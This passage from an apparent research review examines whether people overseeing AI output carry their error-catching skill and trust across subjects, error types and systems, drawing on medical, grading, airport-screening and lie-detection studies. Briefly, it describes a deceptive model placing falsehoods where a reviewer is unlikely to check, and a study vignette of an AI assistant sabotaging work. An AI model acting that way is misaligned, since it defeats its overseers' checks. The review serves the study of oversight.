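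The test also made transfer easier than it would be at work. It came straight after the lesson, and the researchers told trained participants that the law might help with many of the problems. Gick and Holyoak's work on the tumour puzzle showed that such a hint can make a large difference. But the hint probably doesn't explain all of the transfer, because Fong and colleagues found signs in their fourth experiment that formal training in statistics still helped when they tested people entirely outside the setting of the course.

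Subject matter still affected whether people thought of the rule. They reasoned statistically on 75% of the problems in which chance was obvious, 48% of those about measurable things and 33% of those about taste. When they did, the quality of their answers did not differ significantly between the three types of problem. An overseer who knows the rule could therefore question an AI's claim that a drug works because nine of twelve patients improved, even without knowing pharmacology. She is less likely to think of the rule when the AI writes that patients "tend to prefer" one clinic, since that doesn't look like a claim about a sample.

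### Doctors who trusted the wrong labels

Doctors' reasoning skills may not carry over to judging an AI's output. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, by Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, found that graduate training in psychology and medicine had large effects on how people reason about everyday events. But in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), most doctors believed an AI's mistaken classification even when they were given the evidence against it.

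In the first experiment, 105 doctors each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The doctors read that an AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both was 50, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

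The doctors' own decisions helped hide the error. They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 patients in the first group would recover and about 14 of the 30 in the second, so a doctor who only counted recoveries would think the AI had been right. To see the mistake, the doctor had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but the average doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. An overseer who acts on an AI's output can likewise produce misleading evidence in its favour.

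The second experiment used a drug that had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took it, so the correct rating was 0. The 118 doctors rated it 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

*The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025) reported similar mistakes by members of the public in an earlier version of the task. Doctors and the public are difficult to compare because no single experiment tested both. The public also had either a tight or a generous budget for the drug, and the researchers did not say that the labels came from an AI. With a generous budget, the public gave the drug to both groups of patients at similar rates, although they still rated it as more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients. The doctors therefore did no better than the public,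 and they may have followed the labels more closely.

Because the disease was invented, the doctors couldn't use their medical knowledge and had to rely on their general ability to weigh evidence, which was not enough. The experiments don't show that doctors are as bad as the public at catching an AI's mistakes about real diseases. Vinas and colleagues also suggest that the doctors may have deferred sensibly, since their training teaches them to follow established classification systems. That could explain whom they treated, but it explains the ratings less well, because there the doctors were reporting what they had learned and no patient was at risk.

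The results are compatible with what Lehman and colleagues found. A person can use a principle well on a written problem and still not think of it while treating sixty patients in a row. Teaching people what to look for seems to help. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* describes an experiment in which Barberia and colleagues prompted people to pay more attention to patients who did not receive a drug. Those people were less likely than an untrained group to believe that a useless drug worked, and both groups judged a working drug accurately. So the lesson, which required no medical knowledge, improved people's judgment without making them doubt every drug.

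### Experts who did know the subject

Subject knowledge helps when it applies. In *Do as AI say*, radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine rated the quality of diagnostic advice, some of which was inaccurate and some of which was labelled as coming from an AI. The radiologists rated inaccurate advice 1.00 point lower than accurate advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.40 points lower. This is probably the closest available comparison of doctors checking AI advice inside and outside their own field.

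The radiologists also rated advice labelled as AI about half a point lower than advice labelled as human, whether or not it was accurate. They were better at telling good advice from bad, and also more inclined to doubt the AI.

Experience within a field also helps people catch AI errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the three groups rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly, so even the very experienced readers, who had studied mammograms for years, were wrong more than half the time.

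Two studies of endoscopy, in which doctors examine the gut with a camera, suggest that experts are not always better overseers. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* found that experts were worse than non-experts at telling good AI advice from bad. They more often accepted a wrong warning of an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The researchers think the experts were being careful, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed adenoma. If so, the experts accepted the AI's false alarms because they had chosen a low threshold for suspecting disease.

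In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looked for disease in the oesophagus with help from an AI. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI had also given the correct answer. Non-experts were more likely to use a correct suggestion to fix a mistake. Expertise in the subject did not guarantee knowing when to listen to the AI.

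Subject experts may also fail to check things that have little to do with their subject. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how researchers compared an AI system's answers about papers in their own field with the papers themselves. They were exacting about numbers, tables and mathematics, but only one of ten deliberately checked the system's citations. The others noticed wrong citations by accident, if at all. Invented citations are a well-known failure of language models, and the hospital's code reviewer might have looked for them first. The study included no non-experts, so we can't tell whether they would have been more careful.

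### Which parts depend on the subject

To check an AI system's output, an overseer needs something to compare it with. A hospital reviewer who doesn't know much medicine can still compare it with a document, such as a patient's chart, but when the check requires a doctor's knowledge, her review procedures can't supply it.

The size of the loss therefore depends on what the model gets wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she catches 80% of the errors that a comparison with the chart would reveal and 10% of those that take medical knowledge to see. A doctor, who is less systematic about the chart, catches 60% of the first kind and 70% of the second. If the chart would reveal 70% of the model's errors, she catches 59% of all errors and the doctor 63%. If the chart would reveal only 30% of them, she catches 31% and the doctor 67%. The same reviewer could therefore seem nearly as good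 as a doctor in one hospital and much worse in another.

Knowledge of how models fail carries over only in part. Models can turn a vague remark into a confident claim in any subject, and an overseer can learn about this tendency from code reviews or meeting notes. Recognising an example in an unfamiliar subject is harder. "The scan rules out a clot" may be a fair summary of a radiologist's report or a serious exaggeration, depending on what that kind of scan can show. A reviewer could compare the sentence with the report, but she would have to suspect it first, and to someone without medical training it looks no more doubtful than the sentences around it.

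She would probably also send back too many correct summaries at first. Doctors use hundreds of abbreviations, and until she learns them, she can't tell a real one from one the model made up.

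## Does skill at catching one type of failure help with other types?

Even with the same model and the same kind of patient, the hospital's reviewer could encounter errors she hasn't learned to catch. If the model stops inventing diagnoses and starts leaving out allergies, she can no longer find its errors by checking each claim in the summary against the chart. She has to read the chart and check that the summary includes what it should.

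To see whether skill carries over between failure types, researchers would have to compare each person's results on one type with their results on another. If twelve reviewers catch, on average, half of the invented facts and half of the omissions, six may have caught everything and the other six nothing, or six may have caught all the invented facts and the other six all the omissions. The studies below in which people checked AI output report averages or general impressions, so they are better evidence of which errors are hard to catch than of whether people who are good at catching one type are also good at catching another.

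### Scores that are too generous or too harsh

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts could find errors made by an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some scores by at least two points. After they dropped the changes that nobody could check from the video alone, 26 planted errors remained, with 9 scores too high and 17 too low.

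If we count an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 as a catch, the experts caught 51% of the generous errors and 40% of the harsh ones. They also rejected 10% of the AI's sound scores. These rates give a d' of about 1.3 for generous errors and 1.0 for harsh ones.

That gap is weak evidence that undeserved praise is easier to catch. The size of an error mattered more than its direction, since the experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. If the nine generous errors were larger, their size alone could explain the gap. Dong and colleagues have released the individual ratings, so someone could check whether the experts who caught the most generous errors also caught the most harsh ones. With only 12 experts, though, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.58 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

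After seeing the AI's scores, the experts changed their own for only 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the sound scores. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people can recognise a problem without acting on it. But these experts had already scored the video, so the right response to a bad AI score was to keep their own. An overseer who sees the AI's answer first has no earlier judgment to return to.

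### Which wrong grades teachers let stand

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) compared the same two directions of error in a much larger group, 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list marking its five answers as right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some exercises had four right answers and deserved an 8, while others had one and deserved a 2. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had suggested the grade, and half that an AI had. They then gave their own grade.

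| Suggested grade | Supposed source | Average distance from fair grade | Share of the error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | Colleague | 1.38 | 46% |
| Too harsh | AI | 1.58 | 53% |
| Too generous | Colleague | 1.93 | 64% |
| Too generous | AI | 1.81 | 60% |

The last column divides the distance by three, which is how far off a teacher would be after leaving the 5 unchanged. Teachers let more of a harsh grade stand when they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.20 points. Adjusting for the teachers' subject, region and background raises it to 0.30 (margin of error 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap under the human label. For generous grades the adjusted difference was −0.11 (margin of error −0.63 to 0.41), so an effect as large as the one for harsh grades is still possible there.

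The direction of the error mattered more than who had supposedly suggested the grade. In every case, teachers left more of the error in place when it favoured the student. This may have little to do with oversight, since many teachers would hesitate to give anyone a 2. Dong and colleagues found the reverse, which suggests that neither direction is harder to catch in general. People's own preferences about the outcome probably affect which errors they correct.

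The list showed the teachers which answers were right, so they didn't have to find errors themselves. The experiment therefore measured their willingness to correct an AI's error more than their ability to notice one. No teacher saw a correct grade, so the experiment couldn't measure a false alarm rate, and no teacher saw both kinds of error.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes a grader look competent. Teachers' ratings of the grader's ability fit this explanation, but they gave those ratings after the grade and may have been justifying what they had already done. If the explanation is right, how readily people doubt depends on the type of failure. The hospital's reviewer might question an AI's reassuring summary and accept an alarming one, much as the endoscopy experts accepted false warnings of a growth.

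*Plausibility as Failure* covers a wider range of errors, but it had only three evaluators, all academics. They rated answers by four chatbots over three rounds and had difficulty with logical contradictions and subtle bias. Every sentence in a contradictory answer can look fine until the reader compares two of them. In one case, a chatbot correctly stated that a UNESCO charter did not exist and then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported the contradiction. They also confused types of fault, for example by treating shallow answers as incorrect. Over the first two rounds, they got used to the criteria but did not clearly become more accurate. The study doesn't report what share of errors they caught, so we can't tell how much harder these errors were to catch than others.

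### Prohibited items that nobody trained for

Airport security has faced this problem for longer. Screeners look at each bag's X-ray image for a few seconds, and nobody can train them on every object that might be dangerous. In experiments on X-ray screening, people practiced finding some targets and were then tested on others, which the AI studies did not do. However, these people were searching for objects rather than judging AI output.

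Skill at finding some knives carries over fairly well to other knives. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had 16 people search 300 bags in each of five sessions. The same four knives appeared throughout the first four sessions, and the catch rate rose from 71% to 80%. The fifth session used four knives of different shapes, and the catch rate was 76%, while false alarms stayed at about 4%. People kept roughly half of their gain. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of that may be familiarity with the task.

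The researchers also tracked people's eyes and found that practice made them more likely to recognise the knife once they had looked at it, but no more likely to look at it. When people did look at the knife, the catch rate rose from 77% to 89% with practice, then fell to 85% with the new knives. Similarly, an overseer can read every line of a summary and still not see what is wrong with one of them.

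Transfer between kinds of object is much weaker, at least after narrow training. In *Diversity during training enhances detection of novel stimuli*, Gonzalez and Madhavan trained 12 people to find objects from one category, such as guns, and another 12 to find objects from five categories (guns, knives, scissors, glass objects and metal tools). The next day, both groups and 12 untrained people looked for dangerous objects outside these five categories, without seeing a list of them first.

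| Training | Catch rate in training | Catch rate on new kinds | False alarm rate on new kinds | d' on new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 85% | 35% | 28% | 0.2 |
| Five categories | 72% | 69% | 11% | 1.7 |
| None | – | 30% | 20% | 0.3 |

People who had trained on one category did no better on new kinds of object than people with no training. Yet they had looked like the better group on the first day, so a manager who judged the two courses by scores at the end of training would have chosen the one whose skills didn't transfer.

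The size of the difference is hard to trust. The groups were tiny, and the statistics reported for one comparison between two groups of 12 imply a sample of 48. A related experiment provides even weaker evidence. In *The relationship between stimulus-response mappings and the detection of novel stimuli*, Madhavan and Gonzalez (2009) reported that varied practice made people slower to learn but better at detecting new threats. They give a p-value of 0.051 for the comparison on new threats, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

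Other work points the same way. Brunstein and Gonzalez (2010), in *Preparing for Novelty with Diverse Training*, trained 72 people and concluded that a few examples from each of many categories prepare people best for new kinds of threat. They also describe experiments by Smith and colleagues in which performance fell each time new members of a familiar category replaced the ones people had practised on, then recovered with practice. Even so, people searching luggage did about 14% better with the new targets than they had at the beginning.

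These results roughly match what the theory of identical elements predicts. Two knives share a blade and a handle, while a gun and a coil of wire share very little. A reviewer who has practised on five kinds of AI error is more likely to have seen something like the sixth, whether or not she has learned anything general about errors.

People can also prepare for unknown threats by learning what harmless things look like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) taught one group of 20 people to recognise 14 categories of threat, another to recognise 14 categories of safe item, and a third to recognise both. Everyone then judged 168 bags, half of which contained a threat nobody had seen in training.

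The group that had studied only safe items was better at telling threats from safe items than the group that had studied only threats (d' of 1.46 compared with 1.00), even though it had never been taught what the threats were. It caught fewer threats, 62% compared with 74%, but its false alarm rate was 15% compared with 38%. If it had lowered its threshold for calling an item a threat until its false alarm rate was also 38%, it would have caught about 88%. The group that studied both did nearly as well on each measure as the better of the other two, catching 70% with a false alarm rate of 19%.

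The instructions may account for some of this, because the researchers told people trained on safe items to treat anything unfamiliar as dangerous and people trained on threats to treat it as safe. Some safe items from training also reappeared in the test, but the advantage was just as clear in bags that contained no more than one of them. Similarly, knowing what a good discharge summary contains would help an overseer notice a missing allergy, even if every error she had seen before was an invented fact.

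### Finding one error and missing the next

A single output can contain several types of error, and catching one can make a reviewer more likely to miss another. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. In 1990 Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added artificial lung nodules to chest X-rays, some of which already showed other abnormalities. Radiologists were less accurate at detecting the original abnormalities when a nodule had been added.

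The effect seems to have other causes besides the one its name suggests, which is that people find one thing, feel satisfied and stop looking. Berbaum and colleagues tested it again in 2015 with 20 radiologists, who each read 64 chest images with and without an added nodule. This time the nodule did not reduce their accuracy on other abnormalities or the time they spent looking, but it made them more reluctant to report those abnormalities. In the terms used for overseers, their threshold rose while their sensitivity stayed the same.

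Finding one item also affects what people find next. Biggs and colleagues (2015) studied data from a mobile game in which players search luggage for prohibited items. Players were much less likely to miss a second item when it was identical to the first, and they were biased towards finding items that resembled the first in appearance or kind. A reviewer who has just corrected a wrong dose may therefore notice another wrong number more readily than a diagnosis that contradicts the scan.

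This matters less at an airport, where one dangerous item is enough to stop a bag, and less for an overseer who only accepts or rejects outputs. It matters more at a hospital where the reviewer corrects summaries and passes them on, because a summary with one error fixed and another left in goes into the record as checked.

### Errors that people rarely see

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by asking people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

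Expert radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

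In further experiments in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect mainly to the threshold. People who rarely find anything become less willing to report that they have, so they raise fewer false alarms but also catch less. This caution is sensible when a miss and a false alarm do about equal harm, since a doubtful shape is usually harmless if threats are rare, but it is a bad policy when a miss could kill someone.

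Haste may partly explain why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that they correct most of their misses if they can go back and change an answer. An undo button would be a simple remedy. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still missed many rare targets in simulated luggage when they could correct themselves, so it probably works best for errors that are obvious on a second look.

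If the effect applies to reading AI output, which these experiments did not test, an overseer will catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves. Suppose the hospital's model goes from 100 faulty summaries in 1,000 to 10, and the reviewer misses errors at the rates Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found. She would miss 16 with the old model and 3 with the new one. Patients are still much better off, but each error is nearly twice as likely to get past her.

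Prevalence can also differ between failure types. A reviewer who flags an invented fact every hour may see a dangerous omission once a year. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues made some types of threat rarer than others while keeping threats in half the bags, and people missed the rare types more often. Their statistical model implies that people trained on threats caught about 78% of the common types and 66% of the rare ones. However, the same types, such as grenades and shrapnel, were always the rare ones, and they may be harder to see. The difference also disappeared in a later experiment with more crowded bags.

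Frequent practice on one type of target seems to help people find rare targets only when the two types are similar. Brunstein and Gonzalez describe two 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. People who often found some kinds of tool also got better at finding rarer kinds, but frequent targets from one category didn't help with rare targets from an unrelated one. A reviewer who often sees invented facts might therefore stay alert to invented dates but not to omitted allergies.

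Tests of overseers tend to hide all of this, because researchers need enough errors to count. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the 120 scores their experts saw, more than a quarter. The experts caught 44% of the errors overall, and would probably catch a smaller share if only one score in a hundred were wrong. Airports deal with the problem partly by projecting images of fictional threats onto X-ray images of real bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes, and a hospital could plant errors in the same way.

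### Output made to pass inspection

Deliberate deception differs from the other failure types because the output is meant to make the reader believe something false. An accidental error may come with a clumsy phrase or an odd number that reveals it, but a deceptive output is likely to lack such signs because they would expose the deception. Training on human approval can also make errors harder to spot without any intent to deceive, as it did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

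The closest large body of evidence concerns people judging whether other people are lying. Bond and DePaulo combined these studies in 2006 and found that people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People caught 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies, which is a d' of about 0.2.

Few people, if any, are much better than that. In a second meta-analysis, of 247 samples, Bond and DePaulo (2008) estimated how much people's ability varies after removing random measurement error. The standard deviation was less than one percentage point, so even someone two standard deviations above average would catch fewer than two extra lies in every hundred. The highest scorers did no better than chance would produce in groups of that size. People differed more in how readily they believed others, and the result of a judgment depended more on how credible the speaker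 was than on who was judging. If the same is true of AI, switching to a more convincing model would matter more than changing reviewers.

Training people to detect lies helps a little, but they improve mainly at what they practised. Hauch and colleagues (2016) combined 30 experiments with control groups and found that training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, enough to take an average person to about the 63rd percentile of untrained people. In the 11 experiments that reported lies and truths separately, training improved accuracy by 0.42 standard deviations on lies and only 0.06 on truths. People caught more lies without doubting more true statements, so they had become better at telling the two apart. Courses about what people say worked better than courses about body language, which had almost no effect. When a course taught signs of honesty instead of signs of lying, people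 improved only at recognising true statements.

The analogy with AI holds best when an overseer can judge an output only by how it reads. In a typical lie-detection experiment, people watch a stranger briefly, can't check anything and must decide at once. Usually about half of the statements are lies, whereas deceptive AI outputs are presumably much rarer. If 10 of 10,000 summaries were deceptive and a reviewer judged them as accurately as people judge strangers, she would catch about 5 and wrongly flag nearly 3,900 honest ones.

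Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch lies by watching the liar. When Park and colleagues asked people in 2002 how they had discovered a lie, most had relied on what others told them, physical evidence or a confession. Overseers often have such evidence. The hospital's reviewer can compare a summary with the chart, and a programmer can run the code. A false dose contradicts the chart whether the model made a mistake or was trying to deceive, so a procedure for checking accidental errors can also catch deception, even when the cues that reveal those errors don't help.

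Her choice of what to check may not carry over, though. Suppose a summary contains 100 claims and she has time to trace 20. If she has learned that the model mostly gets doses wrong, she should trace the doses, and she will catch most of its accidental errors. But a model that could predict this would put a deliberate falsehood somewhere else, and she would miss it. If she traced 20 claims at random instead, she would have a 20% chance of finding a single falsehood wherever it was, but she would miss many of the accidental errors that tracing doses would catch.

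## Do expectations formed with one AI carry over to the next?

An overseer has an opinion of a new AI system before she reads any of its output. If the hospital's reviewer spent last year checking a model that was nearly always right, she will probably expect the next one to be accurate too, and read its summaries less closely. This expectation could carry over even if none of her skill at finding errors does.

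The studies below measured what people expected of AI systems and robots, or how much they trusted them. None reported how well people recognise AI writing or how many AI errors they catch, so the studies are evidence about people's readiness to doubt these systems but not about their skill at overseeing them.

### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people the same simulated AI assistant for three tasks. The participants checked sentences for grammatical errors, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. They did the tasks in random order, with ten trials of each. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that it was right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials.

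On each trial, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to be right next time. They also gave this rating at the start of each task, before the assistant had attempted it.

People's beliefs partly carried over from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3.0 points higher in the next, or 4.3 points higher in a simpler analysis.

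These figures probably overstate how much experience carried over. Some people think well of AI whatever it does, so they give high ratings both at the end of one task and at the start of the next. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points for every 10, and the true value could easily be zero.

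That comparison is probably biased in the other direction, because it covers only two changes of task per person. If someone happened to give a high rating at the start of the second task, their rating at the end would tend to be high too, but their starting rating for the next task would look like a drop.

The order of the tasks is better evidence because it was random. Experience with the assistant did carry over, but only a little. The researchers' estimates imply that people who had just seen the assistant get 90% right would start the next task about 5 points more optimistic than people who had just seen it get 30% right (uncertainty range 3 to 8 points).

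Beliefs also affected how often people let the assistant answer. A belief 10 points higher was associated with about 20% higher odds of letting it answer, while people more confident in their own ability did so less often.

### How long a wrong belief lasts

Within each task, people changed their minds too slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In this case it gives

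new belief = old belief + (result − old belief) / (n + t)

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of results seen so far, including this one. The number n is how many results the starting belief is worth as evidence. The researchers estimated n by asking people what they would believe if the next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule implies.

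Suppose n is 10, and the hospital's reviewer starts on a new model believing 90% of its summaries are sound when only 70% are. If the first summary is faulty, the rule lowers her belief to 82%. If she updates at half that rate, her belief falls only to 86%. The table shows her average belief as she checks more summaries.

| Summaries checked | Belief at the full rate | Belief at half the rate |
|---|---|---|
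| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 84% |
| 30 | 75% | 80% |
| 100 | 72% | 76% |

She would come within 5 points of the truth after 30 summaries at the full rate and after about 154 at half the rate. If a year with the old model had given her starting belief the weight of 100 results instead of 10, she would need 300 summaries at the full rate and about 1,500 at half the rate.

The example assumes that people keep learning at half the rate, but the participants saw only ten trials per task. It also assumes that the reviewer finds out whether each summary was sound, as the participants did.

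### Judging one system by another

The assistant in that experiment stayed the same throughout, but people also judge one system by another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 people, on how the public reacts when a government's AI fails. In one, people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had wrongly cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person.

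People who worked or had trained in technology showed about the same gap after reading a similar story (5.30 and 4.78). In a later study, the gap didn't vary significantly with people's scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms. Knowing more about AI in general doesn't seem to stop people from judging one system by another's failure.

Every group in the news-article studies read about a failure, so the gap may exist only because people already expected algorithms to get benefits wrong. The later study partly addressed this problem by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of such calculations are inaccurate, but the gap remained (5.44 and 4.77). Participants also thought that algorithms resembled one another more than people did, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the gap. When Longoni and colleagues told people that the systems had little in common, the gap disappeared.

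*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four more experiments in which people generalised more from an AI's errors than from comparable human errors, but explains the result differently. People seem to think that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. Which explanation is right matters when a hospital changes models. If people distrust the new model because they think all models are alike, it may help to tell them that it comes from another company and works differently. If they think AI never learns, they may need to see that someone has fixed the old model's errors.

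A bad experience can also put people off systems that do unrelated work. Biswas and colleagues report that in *One Bad Apple*, by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), people who had seen one algorithm perform poorly became less willing to use others. They had apparently lost some faith in how well people and AI can work together.

People generalise from bad conduct as well as from bad performance. In experiments reported in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), some participants read about an office assistant that deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, while others read about one that installed ordinary software. All participants then rated how likely various assistants were to behave immorally on a scale from 1 to 7.

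In the first experiment, sabotage by a chatbot assistant raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, and sabotage by a human assistant raised the rating of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and people rated AIs and humans in general. One bad AI raised the rating of all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, but one bad human barely changed the rating of all humans, from 4.05 to 4.15.

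Manoli and colleagues suggest that expectations carry over from one AI to another because people see AIs as more alike than humans are. Another possible reason is that people have much less evidence about AIs. An adult has known hundreds of other people, so one more saboteur should hardly change their view of humanity. Someone who has used only two or three AI systems has reason to learn more from a bad one. Carry-over matters most to an overseer when a model deliberately deceives her, since catching one model in a lie could make her suspect all the others.

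Trust in one system may carry over to another as easily as distrust does. In *Multi-device trust transfer*, Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022) showed 600 people an animated video of a self-driving car parking successfully. Half rated their trust in a self-driving truck before and after the video, and the other half rated their trust in a delivery drone. Trust rose by about the same amount for both. Every participant saw the car succeed, so there was no comparison group, and some of the rise may have come from answering the same questions twice. Some participants also thought of parking and flying as the same kind of automatic driving, so the drone may not have seemed very different from the car.

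People also draw different conclusions from an AI's success or failure depending on how hard the task would be for a person. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people read too much into an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy and its successes on tasks that humans find hard. A reviewer who sees a new model recognise a rare syndrome might therefore stop checking the dates it gives. That would be a bad reason to stop, because Zhou and colleagues found that models can fail on easy questions while succeeding on hard ones.

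### People who keep systems apart

Some experienced operators seem to judge each system separately. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Joseph Lyons and colleagues put 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. On each of six flights, a pilot watched four drones for errors and chose one to strike a target. On four of the flights, one drone was unreliable.

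Earlier laboratory studies found that one unreliable component makes people trust the others less, which researchers call the pull-down effect. The pilots did not trust the reliable drones significantly less when an unreliable one was present. But with only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also included no novices, so it can't show that the pilots' experience explains the result. The pilots could also compare the drones side by side, whereas the hospital's reviewer works with her models one after the other.

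Lyons and colleagues gave some drones different names and capabilities, but this made no clear difference to the pilots' trust. Names may matter more to people who aren't pilots. In an experiment by Okuoka and colleagues, some participants saw a different animated character, with its own name and voice, in charge of each vehicle. They carried over less general trust than participants who saw one character move from the first vehicle to the second, although neither group differed clearly from people who saw no character. A model upgrade that keeps the same product name and chat window is similar to keeping the same character across both vehicles.

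*Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024) found little carry-over even when the robot stayed the same. In virtual reality, people worked with a robot that repaired damaged tubes on a spaceship, then rated how much they would trust it with ten warehouse jobs. For one group, the robot made four mistakes during training, such as announcing that it was going to the wrong corridor. Median trust was 3.40 out of 5 among people whose robot had worked well, 3.35 among those whose robot had made mistakes, and 3.30 among those who had never worked with it.

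Each group had fewer than 30 people, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. People may also have had good reason to forgive the faulty robot, because it recovered from its mistakes and the researchers had planned no errors for the main session.

People who had worked with the robot on the spaceship trusted it more to fix broken equipment in the warehouse, even if it had made mistakes. Median trust was 3.5 among those whose robot had worked properly and 3 among those whose robot had been faulty, compared with 2 among people who had not worked with it. They had probably noticed on the spaceship that the robot had a welding tool, which was not obvious from its appearance in the warehouse. Carrying over this knowledge fits the theory of identical elements, because it applied to both jobs.

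Law and colleagues concluded from a third study that how trust carries over depends on the person. As the task people had watched became more similar to the one they were rating, trust rose for 12 of 52 people, fell for 23, and showed no relationship for 17. But each person rated only four pairs of tasks, and a correlation based on four points can take almost any value by chance, so the results are weak evidence that people differ in this way.

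### More suspicion, same skill

Suppose the reviewer usually catches 60% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. After six months with a very poor model, she is so suspicious that she catches 80% of the next model's faulty summaries and wrongly flags 25% of its sound ones. Her threshold for flagging a summary has fallen, but her sensitivity (d') is still about 1.5, since it was 0.25 + 1.28 before and is 0.84 + 0.67 now.

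If she had spent the six months with an excellent model instead, her threshold might have risen. The table compares the three cases for 1,000 summaries, 50 of them faulty.

| What she expects | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught | Sound summaries flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An excellent model | 40% | 4% | 20 | 38 | 1.5 |
| An ordinary model | 60% | 10% | 30 | 95 | 1.5 |
| A very poor model | 80% | 25% | 40 | 238 | 1.5 |

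Working with the very poor model helped the reviewer catch ten more errors than usual, but she also flagged 143 more sound summaries. A manager who looked only at catch rates would miss these false alarms and might conclude that the experience had been excellent training. If each sound summary takes five minutes to recheck, catching the ten errors adds about 12 hours of work. The hospital may find that worthwhile if the errors are missing allergies, but it could have had the same result by telling her to flag more.

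This example is arithmetic, not an experimental result. The nearest evidence comes from Altay and Gilardi, who found that labeling headlines "AI-generated" made people doubt true and false ones alike. A suspicious reviewer might also read for longer or trace more claims to their source, which could raise her d'.

### When carrying a belief over makes sense

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. Someone who knows nothing about a new system can reasonably use what they know about a similar one. If the accuracy of old and new systems varies about equally around the same average, a sensible starting belief is

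best guess = average + r × (old system's accuracy − average)

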